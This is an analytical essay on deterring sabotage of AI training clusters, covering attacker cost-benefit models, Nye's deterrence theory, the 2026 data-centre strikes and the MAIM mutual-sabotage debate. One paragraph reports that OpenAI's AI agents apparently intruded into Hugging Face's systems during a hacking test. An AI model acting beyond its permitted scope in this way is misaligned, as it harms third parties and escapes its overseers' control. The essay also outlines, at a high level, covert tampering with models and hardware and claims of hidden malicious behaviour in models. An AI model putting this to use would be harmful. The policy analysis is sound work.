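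*Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports evidence that Iranian hackers have used AI to attack critical infrastructure. Iran was already a suspect in many such cases, so AI changes its capabilities more than it changes the list of suspects. Defenders can use the same models to search logs and compare code, and Lohn concludes that AI's effects on attackers and defenders vary too much for a single overall answer.

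AI can also carry out an attack that no person intended. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI could trace the intrusion because it had records of its agents' actions, but an outside investigator who began with the usual kinds of attacker might have spent months looking for a government behind it.

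## Can the threat of retaliation deter attacks on training clusters?

*Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (Nye, 2017) defines deterrence as making someone believe that they will lose more from an action than they gain. Whether a threat of retaliation deters an attacker therefore depends on the attacker's own estimate of the odds of being caught, even if that estimate overrates or underrates the government's investigators.

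### The attacker's calculation

A state that cares only about its own costs and benefits should attack a training cluster if

*s* × *G* > *C* + *q* × *r* × *P*.

Here *s* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *G* is what success is worth to the attacker, and *C* is the cost of mounting the attack. *q* is the chance that the victim's government correctly attributes the attack, *r* is the chance that it then responds, and *P* is the damage the response does to the attacker. Baliga and colleagues start from the same idea, then add several suspects and false alarms.

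Suppose *s* = 0.3, *G* = 10, *C* = 0.1, *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.4. The attack brings in 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, or 2.9 after the cost of mounting it. The attacker has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 chance of suffering the penalty. To deter the attack, the penalty must exceed 2.9 ÷ 0.2 = 14.5, almost one and a half times what success is worth. If better defenses cut the chance of success to 0.1, the attacker expects to gain 0.9, and any penalty above 4.5 is enough.

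The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change from the starting example | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.5 |
| Chance of attribution rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 9.1 |
| Chance of a response rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | 7.3 |
| Cost of mounting the attack rises from 0.1 to 1 | 10 |
| Chance of success falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Chance of attribution falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 72.5 |

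These numbers are invented, and different starting values would change which improvement helps most. But the last row shows why a well-hidden attack is hard to deter by punishment. An attacker that thinks it has a 90 percent chance of escaping blame will be deterred only if the penalty is more than seven times the value of success.

Defense alone could deter the attack only if it cut the chance of success to 1 percent, where the expected gain of 0.1 just covers the cost. That standard is very high because an attempt costs so little. Lohn lists 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, including that successful defense does not discourage attackers. The inequality suggests a plausible reason, which is that an attacker who fails nine times out of ten still comes out ahead if each attempt costs little and nobody punishes the failures.

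### Nye's four means of deterrence

Nye thinks people misunderstand deterrence because of the Cold War. The United States wanted to prevent every nuclear attack, but it tries to deter crime without expecting to stop all of it, and he thinks most hacking is more like crime. He describes four ways to discourage an attacker: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Some theorists would call only punishment, or only punishment and denial, deterrence, but Nye regards this as mainly a dispute about words.

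Punishment doesn't have to take the same form as the attack. Nye cites RAND researcher Martin Libicki's ladder of responses, which runs from diplomatic and economic measures through cyberattack and physical force to nuclear weapons. The victim's government could sanction the attacker's chip companies, for instance, even if the attacker had no training cluster to sabotage in return.

Nye's most encouraging example of punishment concerns theft. China responded to the 2014 indictment of its army officers by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues. In the summer of 2015, the US government signaled that it was considering sanctions. That September, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. China had previously refused to distinguish commercial spying from other spying. Skeptics pointed out that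 some theft from China continued, and Nye says only that China's behavior had "perhaps" changed along with its stated policy.

A covert attack on a training cluster would be harder to deter. Commercial theft involved many similar incidents over many years, so American investigators had many chances to identify the thieves, and the threat of sanctions could apply to the whole pattern. Sabotage of an important training run might happen only once, so the attacker would face a single investigation, which might not start until long after the run had finished.

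A victim can punish an attacker without identifying it by publishing the attacker's code. Other organizations can then fix the flaws it exploited, which makes the code worthless. Nye notes that this can be expensive for an attacker who used previously unknown flaws. The approach would suit training clusters fairly well because they use standard servers, so the same fix could protect many sites. But the attacker's loss would still be small compared with the benefit of delaying a rival at a critical moment.

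Denial doesn't depend on attribution either, and it includes recovering from attacks as well as keeping attackers out. One of Nye's examples of resilience is a stockpile of spare industrial generators and transformers, which he calls expensive. For a training cluster, a spare transformer could cut a delay from many months to days or weeks, so an attacker who knew about it would have less to gain. But Nye thinks denial works best against criminals and small states. He expects a major power's military or intelligence service to get through most defenses if it has enough time. These attackers also have the strongest motive to sabotage frontier AI.

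Entanglement means that an attack would also hurt the attacker because the two economies depend on each other. In Nye's example, a Chinese attack on the American power grid would damage China's own economy even if the United States never retaliated. This restraint probably does little to protect a training run. A blackout stops factories and shops that trade with China, but an unfinished model has no customers, and a rival may benefit from its delay. The supply chain creates some entanglement, because Chinese manufacturers of data center parts might lose sales if American companies suspected sabotage. North Korea trades little with anyone, so it would not have even this reason to hold back.

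Breaking a norm can damage a state's reputation, but only if others can attribute the attack to that state with at least some confidence. Nye doubts that governments could ban cyberweapons as a category, because the same program can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it, and inspectors could never verify that a state had none. He thinks a taboo on certain targets is more promising. The United States proposed that states should not damage critical infrastructure in peacetime, and a group of government experts at the United Nations adopted a similar approach in 2015.

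It is unclear whether that taboo would protect a training cluster. The American proposal covers activity that damages critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public. A cluster that serves millions of users might qualify, but one that is training an unreleased model for a private company does not yet serve the public. Governments could settle this by agreeing to name training clusters in the rule, but one that saw a rival's model as a future weapon would have reason to refuse.

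### Why large attacks are easier to deter

Nye quotes Lindsay's 2015 paper *Tipping the Scales*: "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else." Lindsay expects a permanent gray zone in which increasingly skilled adversaries attack important targets, but not the most important ones.

The inequality helps to explain this, because the chances of attribution and response tend to rise with the size of the attack. A victim that has lost a lot will pay for a long investigation, and its government can more easily justify a severe response. Suppose an attack that shuts down a cluster for months is worth 10 to the attacker, with a 0.9 chance of attribution and a 0.6 chance of a response. With the other numbers as before, a penalty of 2.9 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 5.4 is enough, or about half of what success is worth. If a small covert attack is worth only 1, with a 0.1 chance of attribution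 and a 0.2 chance of a response, the penalty has to exceed (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ 0.02 = 10. That is ten times what success is worth, and a government that punishes in proportion to the damage would never impose it.

International law also makes it harder to justify using force against less destructive attacks. States may use force in self-defense against an armed attack, and according to Nye, a cyberattack counts as one only if it destroys property or injures or kills people. Wrecking a site's electrical transformers could meet that test. Faking chip failures to cause a day's delay almost certainly would not, and corrupting a model probably would not either, since the machines would still work. In those two cases, the victim's government could respond with sanctions or indictments, but it would have a weak case for using force.

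None of this matters much for an attack that just adds to the ordinary failures, because a saboteur who wants to stay hidden can delay a run by only a day or so. The troubling exception is an attack that secretly ruins a valuable model. The attacker would gain a lot, as in Lindsay's large attacks, but the victim might never start an investigation, as in his small ones. The last row of the table above shows this case, in which the penalty has to reach 72.5. Whether the attacker is deterred depends mainly on how confident it is that nobody will find the tampering.

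A state that sabotages a cluster to force a company or government to change course has to make its demand known, and the demand points to whoever would benefit. That state can't hide as easily as one that only wants to gain time, which doesn't need to communicate.

### Disrupting attackers instead of threatening them

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2017), in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, argue that deterrence, which relies on threatening force and waiting, doesn't suit cyberspace because rivals' hackers are in constant contact with one another's networks. They recommend persistent engagement, in which a state operates continuously against its rivals' hackers. According to a summary of their article from IDA, a US research institute, the aim is to gain a continuing advantage through the operations themselves, which could also begin to establish what counts as responsible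 behavior.

In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace*, Miller and Pollard (2019) call the idea a central element of the strategy of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking organization.

Under persistent engagement, American military hackers would try to find and disrupt sabotage of a training cluster while the attackers were still building or rehearsing it. This would raise *C* and lower *s* in the inequality. It would also not depend on proving guilt afterward, which is an advantage against covert attacks. Saboteurs are also most exposed during preparation, which took Stuxnet's makers nearly two years.

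But Cyber Command would have to be watching the right team. Persistent engagement should work best against groups that attack often, because they keep using servers and tools that the defender already knows. A team that spent two years preparing one operation on an isolated copy of the target's equipment would give Cyber Command much less to observe. Cyber Command would also need to know what the AI company had seen on its own network, which the company might be reluctant to share.

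The choice between the two strategies may be less stark than Fischerkeller and Harknett suggest. Nye's later essay for The Strategist, *Deterrence in cyberspace*, describes persistent engagement as a way to reinforce deterrence by raising the cost of attacks. In the starting example, raising that cost from 0.1 to 1 reduces the necessary penalty from 14.5 to 10 but doesn't eliminate the need for one. Raising costs and threatening penalties are both compatible with the inequality, and the argument is largely about how much a government should rely on each.

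### Would a government respond on behalf of a company?

An AI company can't impose sanctions or threaten another country with force, so it depends on its government for both. Nye compares cyber deterrence with the American promise to defend allies during the Cold War, when Europeans wondered whether the United States would risk New York to save Berlin. The promise seems to have worked in Berlin, where American troops would have died in any attack. It did not stop the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, where the United States had much less at stake. A rival might similarly wonder whether Washington would risk a serious conflict because a private company's model had turned out badly.

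The company may not want a response. Nye reports that some corporations would rather accept the theft of their intellectual property than face reprisals against their business. An AI company that lost two weeks of training could easily make the same choice, particularly if it sold products in the attacker's country or expected a public accusation to alarm its investors. A rival that expected the company to stay silent would judge both attribution and a response less likely.

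American policy on cyberattacks is deliberately broad. A 2011 White House strategy reserved the right to respond with "all necessary means," including diplomatic, economic and military ones, and the Defense Department put more weight on retaliation in 2015 than it had in 2011. This language could apply equally to an attack on a training cluster or a bank, so it gives a potential attacker little idea of which the government would treat as more serious.

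Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider the lack of a US deterrence policy for AI a serious gap. In *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda led by the security company Irregular and the research organization RAND, they found no clear commitment to protect privately owned AI systems, no declared consequences for attacking them, and no government office responsible for extending existing deterrence policy to AI. Rivals can still see that the United States values its AI. They note that a presidential memorandum of October 2024 made protecting American AI from foreign intelligence services a top-tier intelligence priority. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called US leadership in AI a core strategic goal.

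The paper's experts ranked a national AI deterrence strategy first in importance among all the priorities considered. The researchers first interviewed senior specialists in AI, cybersecurity and policy. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then refined and scored the proposals at a workshop, and their average scores determined the importance ranking. (The chapter on deterrence is labeled tenth in importance, but both ranking tables put it first, so the label is probably a mistake.) Seven other experts judged how hard each proposal would be to carry out.

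With 14 scores, one person changing a rating by a full point moves the average by only 0.07, but that could reorder proposals that were nearly tied. The ranking is better evidence that a group of well-placed people worry about the lack of a policy than that a policy would work. The deterrence strategy is also missing from the paper's top ten priorities by cost-effectiveness, a ranking that accounts for difficulty and how much others are already doing.

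The main proposal is a strategy in two parts. A detailed, mostly classified document would guide the government's decisions, and a shorter public statement would influence rivals. Outside researchers could prepare for this by studying which responses current law allows, how particular rivals would interpret them, and which ones suit the theft of a model, the sabotage of infrastructure, a supply-chain attack or the coercion of staff. Senior officials would have to write the strategy, and they might set up a permanent arrangement for working with the companies.

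Gekker and colleagues want the public statement to be clear enough to believe but vague enough to leave room for judgment. Nye warns that a very precise list of responses invites an opponent to stop just short of what would trigger the next one. He also reports the view of optimists about the 2015 agreement with China that deterrence requires clarity about what a government is trying to prevent. A government could address both concerns by being specific about the forbidden act, such as deliberately corrupting a training run, and general about the punishment.

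Publicly declaring training clusters strategic assets could also backfire, because the government would be telling rivals which buildings are worth attacking. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The risk seems modest for the largest clusters, since anyone can already find them in satellite images, but naming particular sites or weaknesses would be a mistake.

The paper declares several commercial interests. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which tests security for AI companies and governments, and two of them founded it and own shares. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. According to the disclosure statement, the companies could profit from recommendations on security testing, auditing and the control of AI agents. RAND had reviewers without financial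 interests check for bias from these interests. Neither company could sell a deterrence strategy, so the call for one is less suspect than those recommendations, although a security business would presumably benefit from more official concern about sabotage.

Britain has a similar problem in deciding which attacks would call for a national response. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, from the defense think tank RUSI, asks how Britain and its allies could prevent a second attack after a state had caused a Category 1 incident. This is the most serious category, covering attacks that cause sustained disruption of essential services or affect national security. Sabotage of a training run would disrupt no essential service, so it would reach Category 1 only if officials decided that the model mattered to national security. RUSI recommends combining many measures over time instead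 of relying on one large threat. Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* argues that states should punish violations of agreed norms collectively. This would increase the expected penalty if the allies could agree on who was guilty. Agreement would be difficult after a covert attack, because the government with the best evidence might not want to share it.

### The strikes on data centers in 2026

The victims of the recent physical attacks on data centers had little doubt about who was responsible. These attacks therefore test whether fear of a response stops an attacker who expects to be identified.

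The threat of retaliation did not stop Iran from attacking Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026. According to Mint, the strikes damaged equipment and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. In September, Amazon said that it could not restore access to data stored only at two of the sites, although most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies. A training run whose only checkpoints are in one building would be just as vulnerable, and copying them to a second site is a cheap precaution.

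In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, and disrupted its email, payment and navigation services. The buildings also held three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips. Export restrictions make it hard for Russia to replace advanced chips, so the same physical damage may have harmed Yandex more than it would have harmed an American company. Ukraine later struck a data center that Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, was building.

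Mint reports that the Yandex strikes were retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian facilities. If so, the prospect of being attacked in response deterred neither Russia nor Ukraine.

These cases are weaker evidence about peacetime. The *P* in the inequality is the extra damage the attacker expects to suffer because of this attack. Two countries already bombing each other may expect little extra, since the bombing will continue either way. A state at peace with the United States would have much more to lose from an open attack on an American cluster. Nye also distinguishes war from peacetime, and he limits most of his conclusions to peacetime because there was little evidence about how restraint would work in a war.

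Iran's threat against the Stargate site in the Emirates is harder to interpret. About a month after the March strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among its possible military targets in the Gulf, according to Help Net Security. It then threatened the Stargate site but never struck it. Iran may have feared the American response, doubted that its drones would get through, or never intended to attack. All three would look the same to an outsider. Any claim that deterrence has protected training clusters from sabotage so far is uncertain for the same reason.

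### Intruders who are already inside

A state can gain access to a network long before it decides whether to damage it. Nye quotes the journalist Ted Koppel, who wrote in 2015 that anonymous intelligence and military sources had told him Russia and China were already inside the American electrical system and could shut down much of it. The grid suffered no such attack in the years Nye covers, which could mean that deterrence worked or that neither country had a reason to attack.

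Access of this kind weakens deterrence in two ways. The intruder has already done most of the work of an attack, so carrying it out takes almost no further effort. The intruder can also threaten to answer any retaliation with another attack. An American president who wanted to punish China for sabotaging a cluster would have to consider that China might respond by cutting power to several cities. If that fear cut the chance of a response from 0.4 to 0.2, the penalty in the starting example would have to double to 29. Nye suggests that Russia and China may have meant the United States to find some of their code in the grid, as a reminder of what they could do, noting that both countries hide their intrusions better when they want to.

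An AI company might find an intruder in its cluster's management network before any damage was done. That would be the best time to act, but the company and its government would struggle to tell whether the intruder meant to spy or to sabotage. Nye notes that the same code can serve either purpose, and that it is sometimes hard to know which until someone uses it. The company could remove the intruder and publish the code without knowing the intent. But a threat to punish the intrusion as attempted sabotage would be hard to believe, because American agencies break into foreign networks too. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, press reports revealed that the United States had been able to blame North Korea partly because it was already inside North Korea's networks.

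## Would the threat of mutual sabotage restrain a race to superintelligence?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, whereas governments threaten retaliation to prevent sabotage. If one state seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would disable its training clusters. Knowing this, the state would hold back. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, put the idea forward in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

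The proposal is partly a prediction that states will threaten one another's AI projects whether or not anyone plans it. It is also a recommendation that governments accept this and make it safer, for example by telling one another what they would attack and why. Someone could believe the prediction but think the recommendation is unwise.

### Why a state might attack a rival's project

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state should fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. The AI might threaten everyone's survival if it escaped control, or might let the rival dominate everyone else if it didn't.

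Hendrycks later answered his critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), written with Adam Khoja, a researcher at his center. They argue that promises of good behavior wouldn't help, since Russia would hardly trust an American assurance that superintelligence was for peaceful use only. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A country that started one might turn a few months' lead into one that nobody could close.

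In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a lead would be so decisive. They estimated in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal American models if it wanted to. They also expect countries to be able to protect their nuclear forces well enough to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could make a small gap large very quickly. This answers the point about the six months, but much of the case for MAIM then depends on how fast a recursion would run.

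In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive slowly, through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Discoveries also need testing and goods need manufacturing, so even a brilliant AI might take years to give its owner a tangible advantage. If he is right, there may never be a moment when a rival has to attack or be dominated.

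### The ladder from spying to war

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, in which a state turns to a harsher method when a milder one fails.

| Rung | What the attacking state does | Likely effect on a training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learns what the rival is building and where | None directly, but later attacks depend on it |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to tamper with data, parameters or hardware | About a day's delay if hidden among ordinary failures, or possibly a worse model |
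| Overt cyberattack | Disrupts cooling or nearby power plants | Hours or days, or months if it breaks parts that are hard to replace |
| Physical strikes | Destroys data centers or their power supply | Months or years at the sites hit |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens assets unrelated to AI | None directly, but the project becomes more costly to continue |

The last column is based on the record of hardware failures and earlier attacks, not on the proposal. It suggests that the lower rungs are weaker than the proposal requires. Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical strikes probably unnecessary, but that would be true only if an overt cyberattack could reliably break equipment that takes months to replace. Nobody has publicly shown that it could.

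They also think a state could not protect its project. Nothing reliably stops a hypersonic missile from hitting a building above ground. Burying the data centers would take several times as long as ordinary construction and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A rival could attack before they were finished, and insiders and hackers could still get at the computers. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies' security was "remarkably lax" in 2025 and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. But none of this shows that an intruder could do lasting damage through software.

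### Preventing a project instead of avenging an attack

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAD, a government could wait until after an attack to retaliate, as long as it had weapons that would survive the attack, such as missiles on submarines, and knew who had attacked.

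Under MAIM, a government has to act before the rival's project succeeds, because afterward it might be too late. It needs to recognize the dangerous project in time and have a form of sabotage that will work when it is used, but it doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike.

In Wildeford and Delaney's account, MAD works because of seven features. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible and attributable. The victim's weapons would survive it and would almost certainly hit their targets. Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all this. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of these features (an unmistakable trigger, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and may lack the other three.

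Hendrycks and Khoja call the comparison with MAD a teaching device and say that critics have relied on it too heavily. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so it does not need attribution or a surviving arsenal. They have a point, since a company loses its cluster whether or not anyone can name the saboteur. But their reply does not address Wildeford and Delaney's objections about visibility and reliability, which matter more for a preventive threat than for a retaliatory one.

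Hendrycks and Khoja prefer the comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear program. Iran's enemies climbed most of the escalation ladder, from covert sabotage with Stuxnet to the open attack on Natanz in 2025. Covert sabotage did not end the program, and China and the United States could each do far more to retaliate than Iran could.

### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

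Wildeford and Delaney point out that an operator can rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training elsewhere. A run spread across many sites would be even harder to stop. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for now, but it doubts that sabotage can stop such projects, because developers watch training closely and can go back to a checkpoint. In the war games the essay draws on, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. The essay acknowledges that a few games are a limited sample.

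A delay could still matter if it lasted as long as the leader's advantage and the rival wasn't suffering equal sabotage. The day or so lost to well-hidden failures would be far too short.

If AI were speeding up its own development, each month would bring more progress. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has speculated about AI doing a decade's research in a year. A state that stopped such a project for one month would deprive it of ten months' progress at the old pace. This is probably the best argument for sabotage that only delays a project. But the saboteur would need access to the right machines beforehand and would have to strike in the right month.

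In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that even if sabotage works, the threat of it gives a state little reason to hold back. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed.

Suppose winning the race is worth *V*, the project costs *K*, and sabotage stops it with probability *d*. A state that cares only about the average result should race if

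(1 − *d*) × *V* > *K*.

If winning is worth twice what the project costs, sabotage deters the state as long as it works more than half the time. If winning is worth 20 times the cost, sabotage has to work more than 95 percent of the time. The larger the prize, the more reliable the sabotage must be. This is a problem for MAIM because the enormous prize is also what is supposed to motivate rivals to attack.

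One solution is to threaten more than the project itself. If the prize is worth 20 times the project's cost and sabotage works 70 percent of the time, racing has an average net return of 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5 times the cost. To cancel that return, a penalty imposed whenever sabotage succeeds must exceed 5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 7 times the cost. For a $31 billion site like Abilene, that would mean over $220 billion in damage beyond the site. MIRI warns that relying on such threats would turn MAIM into deterrence by punishment and make an uncontrolled war more likely.

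The calculation leaves out two considerations that favor MAIM. A government that thinks it might lose control of its own AI will value finishing first less. Governments also tend to dislike gambles, so a high chance of wasting a huge investment might deter leaders even when the average return favors racing, as MIRI accepts.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. Repeated attacks would show the rival that others were alarmed and might steer it away from the most dangerous methods. The rival would also have to divert money from research to protection. This is plausible but weaker than the original paper's claim that "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly." Hendrycks and Khoja still believe that a state expecting such attacks would hold back from an all-out race.

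### Could a rival tell when to act?

Hendrycks and Khoja consider the start of a recursion a clear case for sabotage. They say disruption would be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival country were engineering the next generation of AI entirely on their own.

MIRI considers this too late. It leaves almost no margin between permitted work, such as AI that writes software, and AI that can design a decisive weapon. Progress toward full automation is also gradual, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. Even developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to guess from outside.

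Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to attack when a line is crossed if it needs inspections to tell whether the line has been crossed. To get inspections, it might have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, which would look a lot like blackmail.

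AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, adds that the easiest things to watch may be poor guides to AI progress. Satellites can count data centers but cannot detect a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less computing than they expected. Conversely, a stockpile of chips might be meant for an ordinary cloud service. Arnold also notes that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from spying to copy it, so monitoring could itself increase tension.

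A simple calculation shows how much damage these doubts could do. Suppose a state expects to lose 100 if a rival's project lets the rival dominate it, and to lose 20 through escalation if it attacks the project. If the attack is sure to work, the state gains on average by attacking whenever it thinks the project is more than 20 percent likely to lead to domination. At that threshold, four out of five attacks would hit projects that would not have led to domination. The threshold falls as the feared loss grows, so a government that fears superintelligence more would be willing to attack on weaker evidence.

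The rival can make the same calculation and might then attack first, to prevent an attack based on a mistake. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," and Arnold describes a similar spiral.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would be just as hard to observe without MAIM. They argue that talks and inspections would reduce the confusion. They also say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They deny that deterrence needs exact red lines, pointing out that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid even though the US government has never specified exactly what would provoke a response.

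The grid's survival doesn't prove that deterrence worked, and everyone would notice an attack on it. If several states lost power, officials would know something had happened, even if they disagreed about how to respond. A recursion, by contrast, could begin with no visible change to the building where it was running.

Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that laws work despite vague words like "reasonable." But courts decide what those words mean, and no court could decide whether a Chinese training run was an unreasonable threat to the United States.

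MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centers. Governments could monitor this far more easily, since chip factories and gigawatt sites are hard to hide, and they would have more time to respond. But the world would give up or postpone many benefits of AI, and better algorithms would gradually make a limit on hardware less effective, as DeepSeek's model suggests.

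### Would a state carry out the threat?

The United States objected to North Korea's nuclear weapons for decades but never went to war to prevent them, whereas Israel and the United States did attack Iran's program. States don't always use force to stop a dangerous project, even when the danger is as well understood as a nuclear bomb.

AI projects seem a harder case. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data center as outrageous. A government would have to reverse those judgments and be confident enough in its fears to risk a war. It might also fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

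Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American position as evidence that a vague threat can deter. But if the threat of a nuclear response keeps China from attacking American infrastructure, it should also discourage China from attacking the power plants that supply an American training cluster. It is hard for them to cite the threat as evidence for deterrence while also expecting China to ignore it when the target is an AI project.

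They are more persuasive about preparation. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects, and military hackers need little encouragement to plan attacks on data centers. They add that ideas about what is acceptable can change quickly, since MAD would have seemed absurd in 1930. Only the higher rungs of the ladder would therefore need a great change in policy.

The number of targets is also disputed. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists the opposite argument, that AI computing is very centralized and relatively easy to destroy. Both can be true, because an attacker might need to hit only one or two sites to interrupt a training run but would need to hit many more to keep the company from starting again elsewhere.

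The effect of the threat depends heavily on what Chinese leaders believe, and the evidence on this is second-hand. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts don't think China is approaching a moment of grave disadvantage. They see the competition as gradual and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. If these accounts, both from Western analysts, are accurate, China currently has little reason to attack an American cluster, and American leaders who know this are unlikely to slow down because of the threat of sabotage.

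Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason than China to sabotage others because it can't compete in AI. But the threat wouldn't be mutual, because Russia has no leading project that the United States could threaten in return.

### A secret weapon can't warn anyone

Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge." Every state must know that the others can and will sabotage it, and know that the others know this too. But a cyberattack usually depends on a weakness the victim hasn't noticed. If China proved that it could shut down the cooling at an American cluster, engineers would look for the weakness and fix it.

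A country can display missiles without making them easier to stop, so the upper rungs of the escalation ladder can serve as a public warning. But those rungs are also the most likely to start a war, and the less risky covert ones are hard to use as a warning.

A covert attack doesn't solve the problem if it looks like an accident. Suppose China slows an American training run by making GPUs fail more often. The company blames a bad batch of chips, replaces them and carries on. China believes it has sent a warning, but nobody has received it. When the run continues, China may conclude that the United States has ignored the warning, and escalate.

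This weakens part of Hendrycks and Khoja's defense. They say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, but also that early attacks would serve as a message that the rival had crossed a line. An anonymous attack can destroy a project, but to serve as a message, the victim has to know who is objecting and to what.

A state could claim responsibility in private. It might tell the victim's government a detail of the attack that only the attacker would know, and say what it wanted stopped. The victim would then know where to look, so the attacker would probably lose that method and need others in reserve. The claim would also give the victim's government the attribution that investigators often take months or years to establish.

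An attacker could also show the result but hide the method, for example by announcing that a certain cluster would stop at noon on Friday and then stopping it. This would be convincing, but it would also warn the operator to watch everything closely that day, and investigators would have the logs of the failure. The attacker would have used up an operation that may have taken years to prepare on a demonstration that delayed the company by a few hours.

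Bluffing might be easier than actual sabotage. Delaney mentions that China could claim to have put hidden malicious behavior into an American model, whether or not it had. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for military work. The claim would be hard to refute, because testing can hardly prove that a model has no hidden flaws. But anyone can make such a claim, and a government that heard it about every new model would soon ignore it.

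A general reputation for skilled hacking may do more to make a threat of sabotage credible than any single demonstration. After Stuxnet, rivals did not need technical details to believe that the United States could damage equipment through software. They could infer from that reputation that sabotage is possible, but not that it would work against a particular cluster next year.

### Is it dangerous to defend data centers?

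The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty strictly limited the missile defenses that the United States and the Soviet Union could build. The reasoning was that a country with a good defense might feel free to attack first, and that its rival would build more missiles to overcome the defense. Hendrycks and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They advise states not to fortify their data centers against one another, so that every project stays vulnerable. They want AI companies to have enough security to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but not enough to keep out the most capable state hackers.

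Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state would confirm its intent to dominate if it refused to negotiate and fortified its project despite repeated attacks. Its rivals could then justify stronger measures.

But a government motivated by fear rather than ambition would also refuse to leave an expensive facility open to sabotage, especially after several attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja object mainly to hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. A buried data center might fit that description and ordinary software updates wouldn't, but many defenses fall between these extremes.

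Operators would want some of these defenses anyway, such as fault-tolerant training and spare transformers. A root of trust keeps out criminals and, to some extent, foreign governments. It is hard to see how a company could make its cluster safe from terrorists while leaving an opening for Chinese intelligence, or how it could be sure that only Chinese intelligence would use it.

Mazarr argues that the nuclear analogy supports the opposite policy. In his view, the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would make first strikes the basis of the system. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and defend its AI sites, keep up with the leaders in AI and make society more resilient. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic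 Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), similarly recommends making the AI industry resilient without restricting its progress.

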